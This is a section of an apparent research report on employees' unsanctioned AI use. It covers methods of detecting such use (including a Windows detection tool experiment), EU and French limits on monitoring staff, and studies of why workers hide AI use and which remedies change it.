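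How well a safeguard works depends on the kind of harm. Code review protects well against faulty changes to shared systems, but Anthropic reviewed research code less consistently. Access controls stop an agent from opening files that its user may not open, but not from misusing the user's legitimate permissions. They also don't stop a worker from giving a chatbot a file she is allowed to read. People can come to approve requests out of habit. Anthropic found that when Claude Code asked staff to approve a command, their review appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every request was harmless.

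The case for tolerating gaps is therefore strongest for chatbots that staff use with public or unimportant material, and for code that someone will review anyway. It is weakest for confidential data and for agents with broad permissions on sensitive systems. A single company-wide value of r would hide this difference.

Nobody has published a measurement of r for any of these kinds of use, but an employer could roughly estimate it from its own investigations. If half of its known incidents came from unlogged use, and it estimated from surveys that a fifth of all use was unlogged, then unlogged use would be about four times as risky as the rest. The true figure would probably be higher, because incidents are harder to discover without a log.

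## Tests of methods for detecting unsanctioned AI use

A detector can show an employer that someone runs an unapproved coding agent on a certain laptop, and the employer can then approve the tool or remove it. The employer also learns something about how much use its logs miss. But detection, unlike logging, usually can't recover what the person asked or what the agent did. Several kinds of record can provide evidence of unsanctioned use, though none covers every way a worker can reach a model.

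### Network records

A web proxy or a cloud access security broker (a service that checks which online software staff use) compares the addresses in traffic logs with a catalogue of known apps. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* describes a catalogue of more than 31,000 apps, with categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers. By default, Microsoft's product can't discover an app outside the catalogue, though customers can add their own entries. Blocking can also miss apps, because a vendor may use different addresses for its web, desktop and mobile versions, and the catalogue may lack some of them.

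This method suits the insurance analyst's visit to ChatGPT because she uses a browser and a well-known address. It suits agents less well. Canale and Soulis point out that if an approved application and an unapproved script call the same provider, the proxy's record lists the same destination for both and does not show which program opened the connection. The proxy records nothing when a model runs on the laptop itself, and it covers a laptop at home only if the proxy's software is installed on it. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, also hides the site name that programs used to send openly at the start of a connection, although name lookups and server addresses may still reveal it.

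An observer can learn a lot from the size and timing of encrypted packets without decrypting them. According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, computed 176 statistics, such as packet lengths, bursts and idle periods, from the traffic of ten downloadable models. They kept the prompt fixed when identifying models and the model fixed when identifying types of prompt, to avoid confusing the effects of the two. Canale and Soulis cite a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a neural network that identified which agent produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where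 1 is perfect.

These studies model an attacker who spies on AI users. An employer has the harder job of finding AI use among everything else on its network. Suppose that 1% of a company's connections go to an AI model, and that a classifier labels 97.7% of AI connections and 97.7% of other connections correctly. Only 30% of the connections it flags would be AI, because other connections are so much more common. The employer would also need equipment on the network path and a classifier trained for each agent and provider, and the result would be a probability that doesn't identify the program or user.

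Traffic analysis also poses a serious privacy risk. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes how an observer could infer sensitive facts about a person from the agents they use over time. An employer that chose traffic analysis to avoid reading prompts could still learn what some of them were about.

### Records on the device

A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer, and security products refresh it every few hours. It will detect Claude Desktop but not a home-made script, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses the programs on the list.

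Continuous device records are more detailed. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record each program that starts, each network connection, and each name lookup together with the program that made it. An employer could set an alert for any program that looks up an AI provider's address and then opens a command line. In principle, this would catch a script that runs for only a few seconds. But the employer has to collect and store far more data, and the records don't show tools that are on the device but unused. Canale and Soulis consider this approach complementary to their own but did not test it.

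Security vendors have also begun to look for agents by name. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its Defender and Intune products would find agents on Windows computers, beginning with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files. The list of supported agents in Defender's documentation now has 23 entries, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. Discovery starts automatically on devices that meet the requirements. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, employers need Defender Plan 2 licences for the staff concerned.

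Defender counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has one entry, so the count is a poor guide to how much work agents do. A list of named products also cannot include an agent that an employee wrote last week.

### Expense claims, app permissions and asking staff

Expense claims and company card statements reveal some AI use without special software, because they show subscriptions and API bills that staff charge to the employer. They don't show the free public tools that most AI users in Gillespie and colleagues' study used.

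Administrators can also review which outside apps staff have connected to their work accounts. Such a review would have found the connection that let attackers into Vercel. Microsoft sells a product that looks for apps with excessive permissions. But a worker can paste text into a chatbot without granting it any permissions, so the review won't detect that use.

Of these methods, only asking staff can detect AI use on private phones and home computers. But it relies on staff answering honestly, and most employees in the same study had concealed some of their AI use. An anonymous survey should get more honest answers and help the employer estimate the extent of unsanctioned use, but it does not show who is using the tools or where.

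The table compares the methods. The ratings for the technical ones follow Canale and Soulis, who judged each method by its design and did not measure its performance. Agent Detector is Canale and Soulis's own program.

| Method | Evidence | Finds home-made agents | Works away from the company network | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy or access broker | Traffic logs matched to a catalogue | Partly | Partly | Which program made the connection; models on the laptop |
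| Traffic analysis | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Partly | No | The user and the program; models on the laptop |
| Software inventory | Installed programs | No | Yes | Scripts; whether anyone uses a program |
| Continuous device records | Programs, connections and lookups as they happen | Partly | Yes | Settings and idle tools |
| Vendor agent discovery | Named agents on managed devices | No | Yes | Anything not on the vendor's list |
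| Agent Detector | Hourly check of programs, connections, settings and history | Partly | Yes | Brief activity; services it cannot identify; browser use |
| Expense claims | Payments | If someone claims the cost | Yes | Free tools and private subscriptions |
| App permissions | Apps connected to work accounts | If they connect to a work account | Yes | Pasted text and uploads |
| Asking staff | Answers | If staff disclose them | Yes | Use that staff conceal |

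### The behavioural twin

Home-made agents are hard to detect with most of these methods because they have no product name. Unknown malware has long posed a similar problem, and security software often detects it by its behaviour. But behaviour may not distinguish an agent from ordinary software development. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, and a developer causes much the same activity by typing "npm install", a routine command for downloading software packages.

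Canale and Soulis turn this into a short argument. They divide what a detector can observe about a running program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

For a program p, β(p) is its behaviour, such as the other programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and ι(p) is its identity, which is any name or address that identifies the software or the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

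For example, two scripts might be identical except for the address they contact every five seconds. Both send commands to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. One contacts an AI model and is an agent, while the other contacts a public index of Python packages and is ordinary automation. A detector that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so whatever its threshold, it either flags both and raises a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent.

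Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, and how much it matters in practice depends on how closely real programs resemble agents. Their definition of behaviour also includes features that might distinguish many real agents from real automation. Models tend to stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent's next command may follow as soon as the answer ends. A detector that measured this pattern could do better than the simple rules they tested, but they leave that comparison to future work.

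A connection to OpenAI shows that a program uses a model, but it doesn't distinguish a program that runs commands from a chat program. The detector therefore looks for programs that both contact a known AI service and run commands.

### The Agent Detector experiment

Agent Detector is open-source Windows software designed to scan a laptop once an hour. Its catalogue has signatures for 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of AI services. During a scan, it reads the list of running programs and their connections, checks whether a program that connects to a model has also started a shell, and examines settings, installed software and the traces Windows keeps of past activity. It never reads prompts or file contents. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds.

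The detector identifies the service behind a connection in one of two ways. A few providers publish addresses reserved for their own service, as Anthropic does for its API, so the detector can recognize them by address. Most providers use shared delivery networks, where the same address may serve many unrelated sites. For these, the detector checks the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of the site names the computer has recently looked up.

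Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. Each contacted a real or simulated AI service, and most ran harmless shell commands. Those that called commercial services used an invalid key, so they received no model output. Some agents worked through an aggregator, a relay or a local model server, one controlled a web browser, and one was active only intermittently.

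They compared these with nine harmless workloads. Three closely matched the agents but contacted non-AI services. Five were common developer tasks, including "npm install". The last was a script that inherited an AI-related setting from the user's account but never contacted a model.

The tests compared Agent Detector with three simple detectors. The first looked for the file names of known AI tools. The second flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third applied the same rule to all programs. Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times and the simple detectors checked about once a second.

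The researchers ran the whole set ten times on one laptop, five times with administrator rights and five with ordinary user rights. They counted a program as detected if a detector flagged it in most of the five runs with the same rights. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

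| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |
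| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) | 0.92 (0.62–1.00) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as they must, according to the argument, if they flag the matching agents. They also flagged "npm install", which was not designed to resemble an agent. On the laptop itself, the broader rule flagged a real coding agent, but also a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop. This is better evidence than the twins that the problem would arise in an ordinary office.

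The precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the researchers chose to include. Without the three twins, the two rules would have scored 0.90 and 0.91. A test with 30 twins would have made the rules look almost useless. Canale and Soulis accept that the figures apply to their test set and not to any real population of computers.

Agent Detector's perfect score is also uncertain because the test was small. A detector that catches only about 74% of such agents would still catch 12 out of 12 about once in 40 attempts, which is why the interval extends that low. By the same method, no false alarms on nine workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third. Even a tiny rate would matter to a large employer. With 5,000 laptops each scanned eight times a day, one false alarm per thousand scans would interrupt 40 people every day.

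Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. If the researchers had required detection in every run, it would have found ten agents, no more than the broader behavioural rule found, but still with no false alarms.

Some of the tests were also used to develop the detector. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers sit behind shared delivery networks. The researchers corrected both faults and reran the tests, so five of the 21 cases in the main comparison show that the repairs worked but are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on new cases. The researchers first blamed the missed agents on a lack of administrator rights. They found the real cause, an error in how the program searched the DNS cache, after runs with administrator rights showed the same gap.

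In a separate check of the tools actually present on the laptop, Agent Detector agreed with an independent script on all nine tools the script covered. The script reads similar records, so both could make the same mistake. When run with administrator rights, the detector also reported two background services as active, one from Claude Desktop and one from Codex. Those services run whether or not anyone uses the application, so an employer that counted them would overstate use.

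### What an hourly scan misses

The main tests were favourable to detection because each scan came within seconds of an agent starting. Canale and Soulis ran two further experiments to measure how detection changes with time.

The intermittent agent ran for about seven minutes while Agent Detector scanned it 40 times at random moments. The agent had an open connection during 18 of those scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, 95% interval 23% to 54%). It caught the agent both connected and running a command in only four scans.

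A detection rate of 15 in 40 is low for one scan but may be enough to catch habitual use. If each hourly scan has an independent 15-in-40 chance of detecting an agent in use, someone who works with one all day has about a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of eight scans. Someone who uses it for 20 minutes a day has a one-in-eight chance each day and about a 93% chance over 20 working days. Later scans would not detect a script that ran only once. These estimates also apply only to agents whose provider has its own addresses, as in this experiment.

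The other experiment covered four services behind shared delivery networks: OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq. In three repetitions, a synthetic agent kept one connection open to each service for six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. All the agents stayed connected, but after 295 seconds the detector could no longer identify any of the services because their names had dropped out of the DNS cache. It lost OpenAI's name after 55 seconds in one repetition and after 10 seconds in another, and never had it in the third. If an agent keeps a connection open for an hour and the detector can identify it for five minutes, an hourly scan has about a one-in-twelve chance of catching it. Agents that open new connections renew the DNS record. In a test of this pattern, the detector identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

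The program largely misses short-lived scripts, agents inside virtual machines, agents that use relays not in the catalogue, agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, and anything on a personal device. Canale and Soulis designed it for employees who don't try to hide what they use, and don't expect it to catch a determined person with administrator rights.

The catalogue also goes out of date quickly. While writing the paper, the researchers found that an earlier edition lacked some of Anthropic's published addresses, and that a folder they had treated as a sign of one GitHub tool now also belonged to another.

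Agent Detector can also miss the kinds of use that surveys and traffic measurements find most often. It is designed to ignore web browsers, which are left to the proxy, so it would not report the insurance analyst's ChatGPT session. It checks tools and addresses against an approved list, but does not check who is signed in. If a developer uses an approved coding agent through a personal account, and the provider has one address for both kinds of account, the detector will treat the use as approved.

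### Whether to tell the user

Employers that detect a tool must still decide whether to monitor it quietly, block it, or tell the user. Vendors mostly favour quiet discovery. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Cloud Apps GenAI app discovery* describes monitoring as "transparent to end users", meaning that they won't notice it, unless the employer blocks an app. Canale and Soulis quote guidance on Microsoft's discovery of local agents that says "end users are not notified or affected".

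Quiet discovery lets the employer see what people do before anyone changes their habits in response, and lets a security team find false alarms without bothering staff. Canale and Soulis favour notices but still recommend a silent trial first, partly so that the employer can complete its list of approved tools.

Agent Detector's developers think a detection tool should also inform the user. In their view, most people who run an unapproved agent do so in good faith, often without knowing that a policy exists, and people can't comply with a rule they haven't been shown. When the program finds unapproved tools, it opens a window that lists them, links to the employer's AI policy and gives a contact address. The user has to tick a box before closing the window. The program records which version of the text the user accepted, and it reopens the window at every scan until the unapproved tool is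 removed.

Such a record doesn't prove that a person read the text, because any program running under the user's account could create the same entry. People could also start dismissing an hourly window without looking, and the researchers list the right frequency as an open question. They did not test whether the notice changes what anyone does.

Blocking an agent can prevent harm that recording its use or showing its user the policy can't undo, such as deleting files or sending a customer database to an outside service. That is a strong reason to block agents with broad permissions on sensitive systems, but the available controls are narrow and sometimes slow. In Microsoft's preview of its Shadow AI page in May 2026, administrators could block only OpenClaw. The setting stops "common ways of running it" on enrolled Windows computers and takes between 15 minutes and eight hours to reach them.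 Canale and Soulis report that the list of detectable agents had grown by November but that administrators could still block only one.

The usual argument against blocking is that people will move to devices the employer can't monitor. Canale and Soulis cite a model by Bello and Hastings (2026) in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline measures did, but that result depends on assumptions about how many people would switch. Employers can also make a different choice for each tool. Blocking may achieve little for a chatbot that staff can open on their phones, but it is more likely to work for an agent on a server that phones can't reach.

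Employers can also block single actions without stopping the agent. Defender's runtime protection looks for malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Microsoft says it checks what the user typed, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. Users see a notification when it blocks an action, while an audit mode only records what it would have blocked. This protects the employer far more than a list of tools can, but it means the employer's software examines the content of people's work.

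### Limits on monitoring staff

In the European Union, an employer that monitors its staff's devices or network traffic is handling personal data, so it needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Consent rarely qualifies because employees are seldom free to refuse, so a ticked box on a notice shows only that the employer informed the worker. Private employers typically rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against their staff's interests. Public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks and need another one.

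The GDPR also requires employers to collect only the data they need for their purpose and to tell people what they collect. If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that a program that scans every laptop each hour needs such an assessment. Their own program stores tool names and no content, but they concede that its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Even a report that omits names may be personal data, since a laptop usually belongs to one person.

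France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave more specific advice on web proxies in its *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026). It accepts that an employer may use a proxy to block sites that the employer's policy forbids. The employer may log who requested which address, when, and whether the proxy allowed it, and should normally keep these logs for six months to a year. The CNIL calls for an impact assessment when at least two of four criteria apply. Two of the criteria are systematic monitoring and the involvement of vulnerable people, and employees can count as vulnerable because of the employer's power over them. On that reading, most employers that systematically monitor their staff's browsing would need an assessment.

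A proxy can decrypt web traffic to look for malicious files. The CNIL advises employers to exempt sites that pose no particular risk, such as those of banks, health services and public bodies, and not to keep the content of decrypted requests unless the proxy finds malicious code. An employer that followed this advice would not keep the insurance analyst's prompt even if its proxy had decrypted it. But the recommendation is not binding, and because it excludes data loss prevention and the analysis of outgoing traffic, it leaves open how far an employer may scan what staff upload to a chatbot.

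French labour law also prohibits employers from collecting information about an individual employee through a device they haven't told staff about beforehand. Companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council before they introduce ways to monitor employees' activity. Any restriction of employees' rights must be justified by the nature of the work and proportionate to its aim, and the CNIL generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. A French employer can therefore run Agent Detector without the pop-up window, but must tell staff about the program first.

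The CNIL enforces limits on monitoring. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) describes a €40,000 fine for a property company that used tracking software on some employees' computers, and an earlier €32 million fine for Amazon over a system that monitored workers' activity and performance. Neither case involved a search for AI tools, which is easier to justify on security grounds than measuring how hard people work. An employer would weaken that justification if it later used the same records to judge performance, since the CNIL warns against reusing proxy data for incompatible purposes. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring as one of the three main subjects of the penalties it imposed in 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the CNIL published new guidance on monitoring staff in July 2026.

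These rules make it easier to justify finding out which tools people use than reading what they write in them. An employer that wants to read the content has a better case in a company workspace, where it can tell staff in advance that it keeps their conversations. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would run their detection program silently on the devices of a group of employees for a few weeks, after informing staff and consulting the works council. The study would report only total counts for each tool, to show how many unapproved agents people run, how many of those are home-made, and how often the detector is wrong.

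## Experiments and field studies on why staff hide AI use and what changes it

When Agent Detector opens its window on a laptop, the user still has the same deadline and the same reasons for wanting the tool. Suppose a personal chatbot would save the insurance analyst ten hours a month. She can use it quietly, or she can ask for approval first. Asking costs her an application and a wait, the answer may be no, and her manager learns that she relies on AI. Quiet use is the better deal for her if

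pS < (1 − a)B + w + d

Here p is the chance that someone catches her, and S is the harm to her if they do. B is the benefit of the tool, a is the chance of approval, w is the burden of applying and waiting, and d is the harm from other people knowing.

Suppose B is 10, w is 3 and d is 2, all in hours of her time, and a is one-half. The right-hand side is then 10 hours. If getting caught would be as bad for her as losing 100 hours, she will take the risk as long as its probability is below 10%. If the probability is 3%, her expected loss is 3 hours. Doubling the punishment would raise that only to 6, so she would still use the chatbot quietly. If her employer instead approved every request and the form took half an hour, the right-hand side would fall to 2.5 hours, and asking would become the better choice.

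These numbers are invented, and some other numbers would favour punishment. The formula also ignores people who follow a rule because they think it is right. It is still useful for comparing remedies, because they change different terms in the formula.

### The compliance budget

The idea that staff weigh security rules in this way predates chatbots. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their reasons were the burdens and benefits of compliance for them personally, and those they thought it had for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines, and that managers should treat this willingness as a limited budget and use it where it matters most.

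On this view, an AI policy competes with every other demand the security team makes. An analyst might accept a rule against personal chatbots on its own, but not on top of monthly password changes and a slow remote connection. The idea comes from seventeen interviews, which can't measure how many demands any one person will accept.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of one multinational company and distinguished three reasons for breaking security rules: people did not know the rule or the risk, following it took too much time, or following it was impossible. Carelessness was rarely the problem. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Some who found the official rule unworkable had invented their own safeguards, which the paper calls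 shadow security. An analyst who deletes a client's name before pasting a file into ChatGPT is doing something similar. The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they were probably more conscientious than their colleagues. *Comply or die is dead*, which analyses interviews with 126 employees, also identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

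### What people lose by disclosing

Psychologists and management researchers have concentrated on d, the penalty workers face when others know they use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that this penalty exists. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the paper's four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined the AI tool expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention using it.

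They were right to expect this. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, a colleague or nobody. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, regardless of the employee's age, gender or job.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the task was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. All the participants came from online samples and judged strangers. Reif acknowledged that a manager who already knows someone as a hard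 worker may react less strongly.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, measured trust instead of competence. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, disclosing AI use always reduced trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results: students' trust in a professor who had used AI for grading was 16% lower, investors' trust in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use was 18% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed AI use was 20% lower. Adding that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it did not help.

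Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. This favors disclosure only if exposure is likely enough. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, exposure would have to reduce trust ten times as much as disclosure does before disclosure became the safer choice. The designer lost 20% by disclosing, so exposure would have to cause a 200% loss, which is impossible.

The closest comparison with technical work is an experiment on code review. In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues showed engineers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower than the others did. LeadDev reports that more than 1,000 engineers took part and that the penalty was 6% for male authors and 13% for female authors.

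The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that the effect was 0.31 standard deviations overall, 0.46 among non-adopters and 0.02 among adopters. Only 41% of engineers at the large Chinese technology firm studied had adopted AI.

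Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of competence (a penalty of 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Labeling the author as junior did lower the ratings.

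This result rules out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company, but a penalty of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation is within the margin of error. Some reviewers may have missed the label, which was part of a short message describing the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label, and in 7 of 236 on code without it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

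The studies disagree about whether familiarity removes the penalty. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann write that a favourable attitude to technology reduced the loss of trust, but frequent AI use did not. They measured individuals' habits, whereas at Microsoft almost everyone used AI for the task and knew that their colleagues did too. Trust may also respond differently from ratings of competence. The penalty probably fades in workplaces like Microsoft but persists in many others. A younger workforce may not remove it either. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated family doctors who advertised their use of AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

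These experiments tested reactions to AI use in general, not specifically to use that broke an employer's policy. The reactions they found give workers a reason to hide even approved use, so d does not fall to zero once an employer approves a tool. The experiments measured what observers thought, but did not test whether anyone moved to a personal account as a result.

### A field experiment on visible AI use

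In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested what workers do when their reliance on AI becomes visible. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories for a fixed $10. They chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, using an HR specialist's ratings to help choose them.

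Almog told one group that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and another that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Both groups knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI, so using the recommendations well should have helped them.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the other group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The effect was no smaller in a third group, who knew that the specialist had also received assurances about their good record on the platform.

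The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether the firm's public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled.

Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the people they rated highly. On average, they lowered a worker's rating slightly more for three extra uses of an AI recommendation than for one wrong answer. According to *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, many of these evaluators had themselves worked with their AI use visible.

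Almog could compare the groups because he had recorded every switch in both. The workers responded to what the evaluator would see rather than to the existence of a record. An employer might be able to keep full logs without discouraging AI use, provided that the people who decide on pay and promotion don't see them. This is an inference, since the instructions did not draw attention to the firm's own records. The experiment also shows only that workers used less AI when it was visible, because they had no unmonitored tool to switch to, whereas office staff could use AI on their phones.

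### Time savings that staff keep to themselves

Admitting that AI saved time can also bring more work. If the analyst tells her manager about the ten hours and is given ten hours of extra files, she loses all the time she saved.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) describes workers who behave as if they expect this. It analyses 1,250 interviews about AI at work conducted by Anthropic's AI interviewer. A software developer said colleagues shared their AI methods freely with one another, but added: "We completely hide it from management and our product people." The developer had finished one exploratory task in 16 minutes, kept this from the employer and taken the rest of the day off as part of a long weekend. Consultants on fixed-price contracts told their peers how much time they saved but hid it from clients. Another worker sometimes added a grammatical error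 to AI-written reports, partly because "people start expecting certain standards from you".

The amount of labour behind a piece of work came up in 38% of the interviews. In 82% of those, workers described hiding that labour or letting it stay hidden, and in fewer than 6% they resisted doing so. These figures include people who handed in finished work without saying how they made it, so they don't show how many deliberately hid saved time, or why. The participants came from crowdwork platforms. A language model did most of the classification, and two people who checked 50 transcripts mostly agreed with it.

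Freelancers have a more direct financial reason to hide AI use. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39% of the freelancers said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and another 7% would not disclose it at all. They believed that a client who objected could end the contract or ask for a refund.

The fear of extra work has some basis. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that some studies found AI had increased the pressure to work faster in certain workplaces. But these accounts don't separate fear of a heavier workload from fear of looking lazy, and the two need different responses. An employer can address the fear of a heavier workload by letting staff keep part of the time they save.

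### Approved tools and quick approval

An approved tool reduces B from the full benefit of AI to the personal tool's advantage over the approved one. The size of the reduction depends on the approved tool's quality. If the approved chatbot runs an older model or refuses long files, the personal tool's advantage remains large.

Many of the Australian infrastructure operators tried to reduce unsanctioned use by supplying staff with an AI tool. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less", and several organisations restricted public tools only after supplying an alternative. These judgments come from people who chose the policy and could not see all the unsanctioned use that continued.

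Netskope's traffic data also suggest that company licences draw staff away from personal apps, since the share of AI users on personal apps fell as company accounts spread. But the number of people on personal apps grew, and customers that bought licences may have tightened their controls at the same time, which could also explain the falling share. A company could test the effect of licences by giving them to randomly chosen departments first and comparing traffic to personal accounts across departments. On current evidence, a good approved tool probably moves a large part of AI use into company accounts but leaves a substantial part outside them.

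The figures that favour this remedy come mostly from companies that sell licences or monitoring. The advice to buy a governance platform has weaker support. PagerDuty, which sells such a platform, found in a survey that office workers hide AI use, but the only support for the idea that a platform would change their behaviour is the company's own claim.

Quick approval acts on w. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from studies of other security rules. Kirlappos and colleagues found 19 employees who said they behaved securely because doing so took almost no effort or was built into another process. For example, staff with no fixed desk could not leave papers out overnight. By analogy, an employer could approve low-risk uses in advance, so nobody has to apply for them.

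A quick approval process helps most when the employer can approve most requests or offer another tool when it refuses one. If the analyst is refused the same day, she is spared a wait but still has as much to gain from using the chatbot anyway.

### Training, reminders and amnesty

Training can help people who don't know the rule, and PagerDuty's survey suggests there are many of them. A short explanation of the two Microsoft Copilots might be enough for someone who has confused them. Training can't help much when a worker knows the rule but finds it too burdensome to follow. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that staff see awareness campaigns for burdensome rules as "more time wasted by security" and become less receptive to the next message, even one about an easy rule.

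A reminder at the moment of use takes less time than a course. Twenty of the employees in the same study said that colleagues' reminders or reactions helped to keep them secure. One had a teammate who turned the screen upside down on any computer left unlocked. Locking a screen takes a second, but giving up a chatbot may add an hour of work, so a reminder not to use one may have little effect on its own. A browser message that appears before the analyst pastes her file, and opens the company's own chatbot with one click, would make the approved tool almost as easy to use as her personal one. The notice that Canale and Soulis designed appears only after an hourly scan has found the tool.

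An amnesty is for people who already have something to hide. In the earlier example, the analyst's expected loss from staying silent about past use is 3 hours. If she confessed and was punished, she would lose 100 hours. Under an amnesty, she would face only embarrassment, which is as bad for her as losing 2 hours, so she would narrowly prefer to come forward. If she thought the chance of getting caught was 1% instead of 3%, she would stay silent. An amnesty is therefore likely to work better alongside some credible detection.

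An amnesty can't stop colleagues from thinking less of an employee who admits to using AI, and Almog's experiment suggests that official reassurance does little about that. An employer could avoid the problem by asking teams to list the tools they use without naming who uses them. That would improve its estimate of how much AI use it doesn't log, which matters more for oversight than knowing who broke the rule first. If the employer repeats the amnesty every year, though, staff may put off disclosing their AI use until the next one.

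### Credit for disclosure

Schilke and Reimann advise organisations to build a culture in which AI use is legitimate. Butler and colleagues' results make this advice plausible, since engineers at Microsoft reported being very comfortable disclosing AI use (6.17 on a seven-point scale for writing code). However, creating such a culture is harder than benefiting from one that already exists.

Almog's experiment gives reason not to rely on instructions to managers, because evaluators still penalised AI use when their own pay depended only on accuracy. Praise for disclosure might fail in the same way if the manager who gives it also writes the annual review. It may be more effective for staff to disclose AI use to the security team and for the reviewer to judge only the finished work.

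What staff have to disclose matters too. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that under a general rule to declare AI use, staff will make compliant statements but continue to conceal what they do. They propose that employers specify which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to check. For example, the insurance company could require the analyst to confirm that she has compared every date in her report with the client's file. A reviewer would learn more from that confirmation than from a ticked box marked "AI used", and it would carry less stigma because it describes her own work.

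### Sanctions and what predicts compliance

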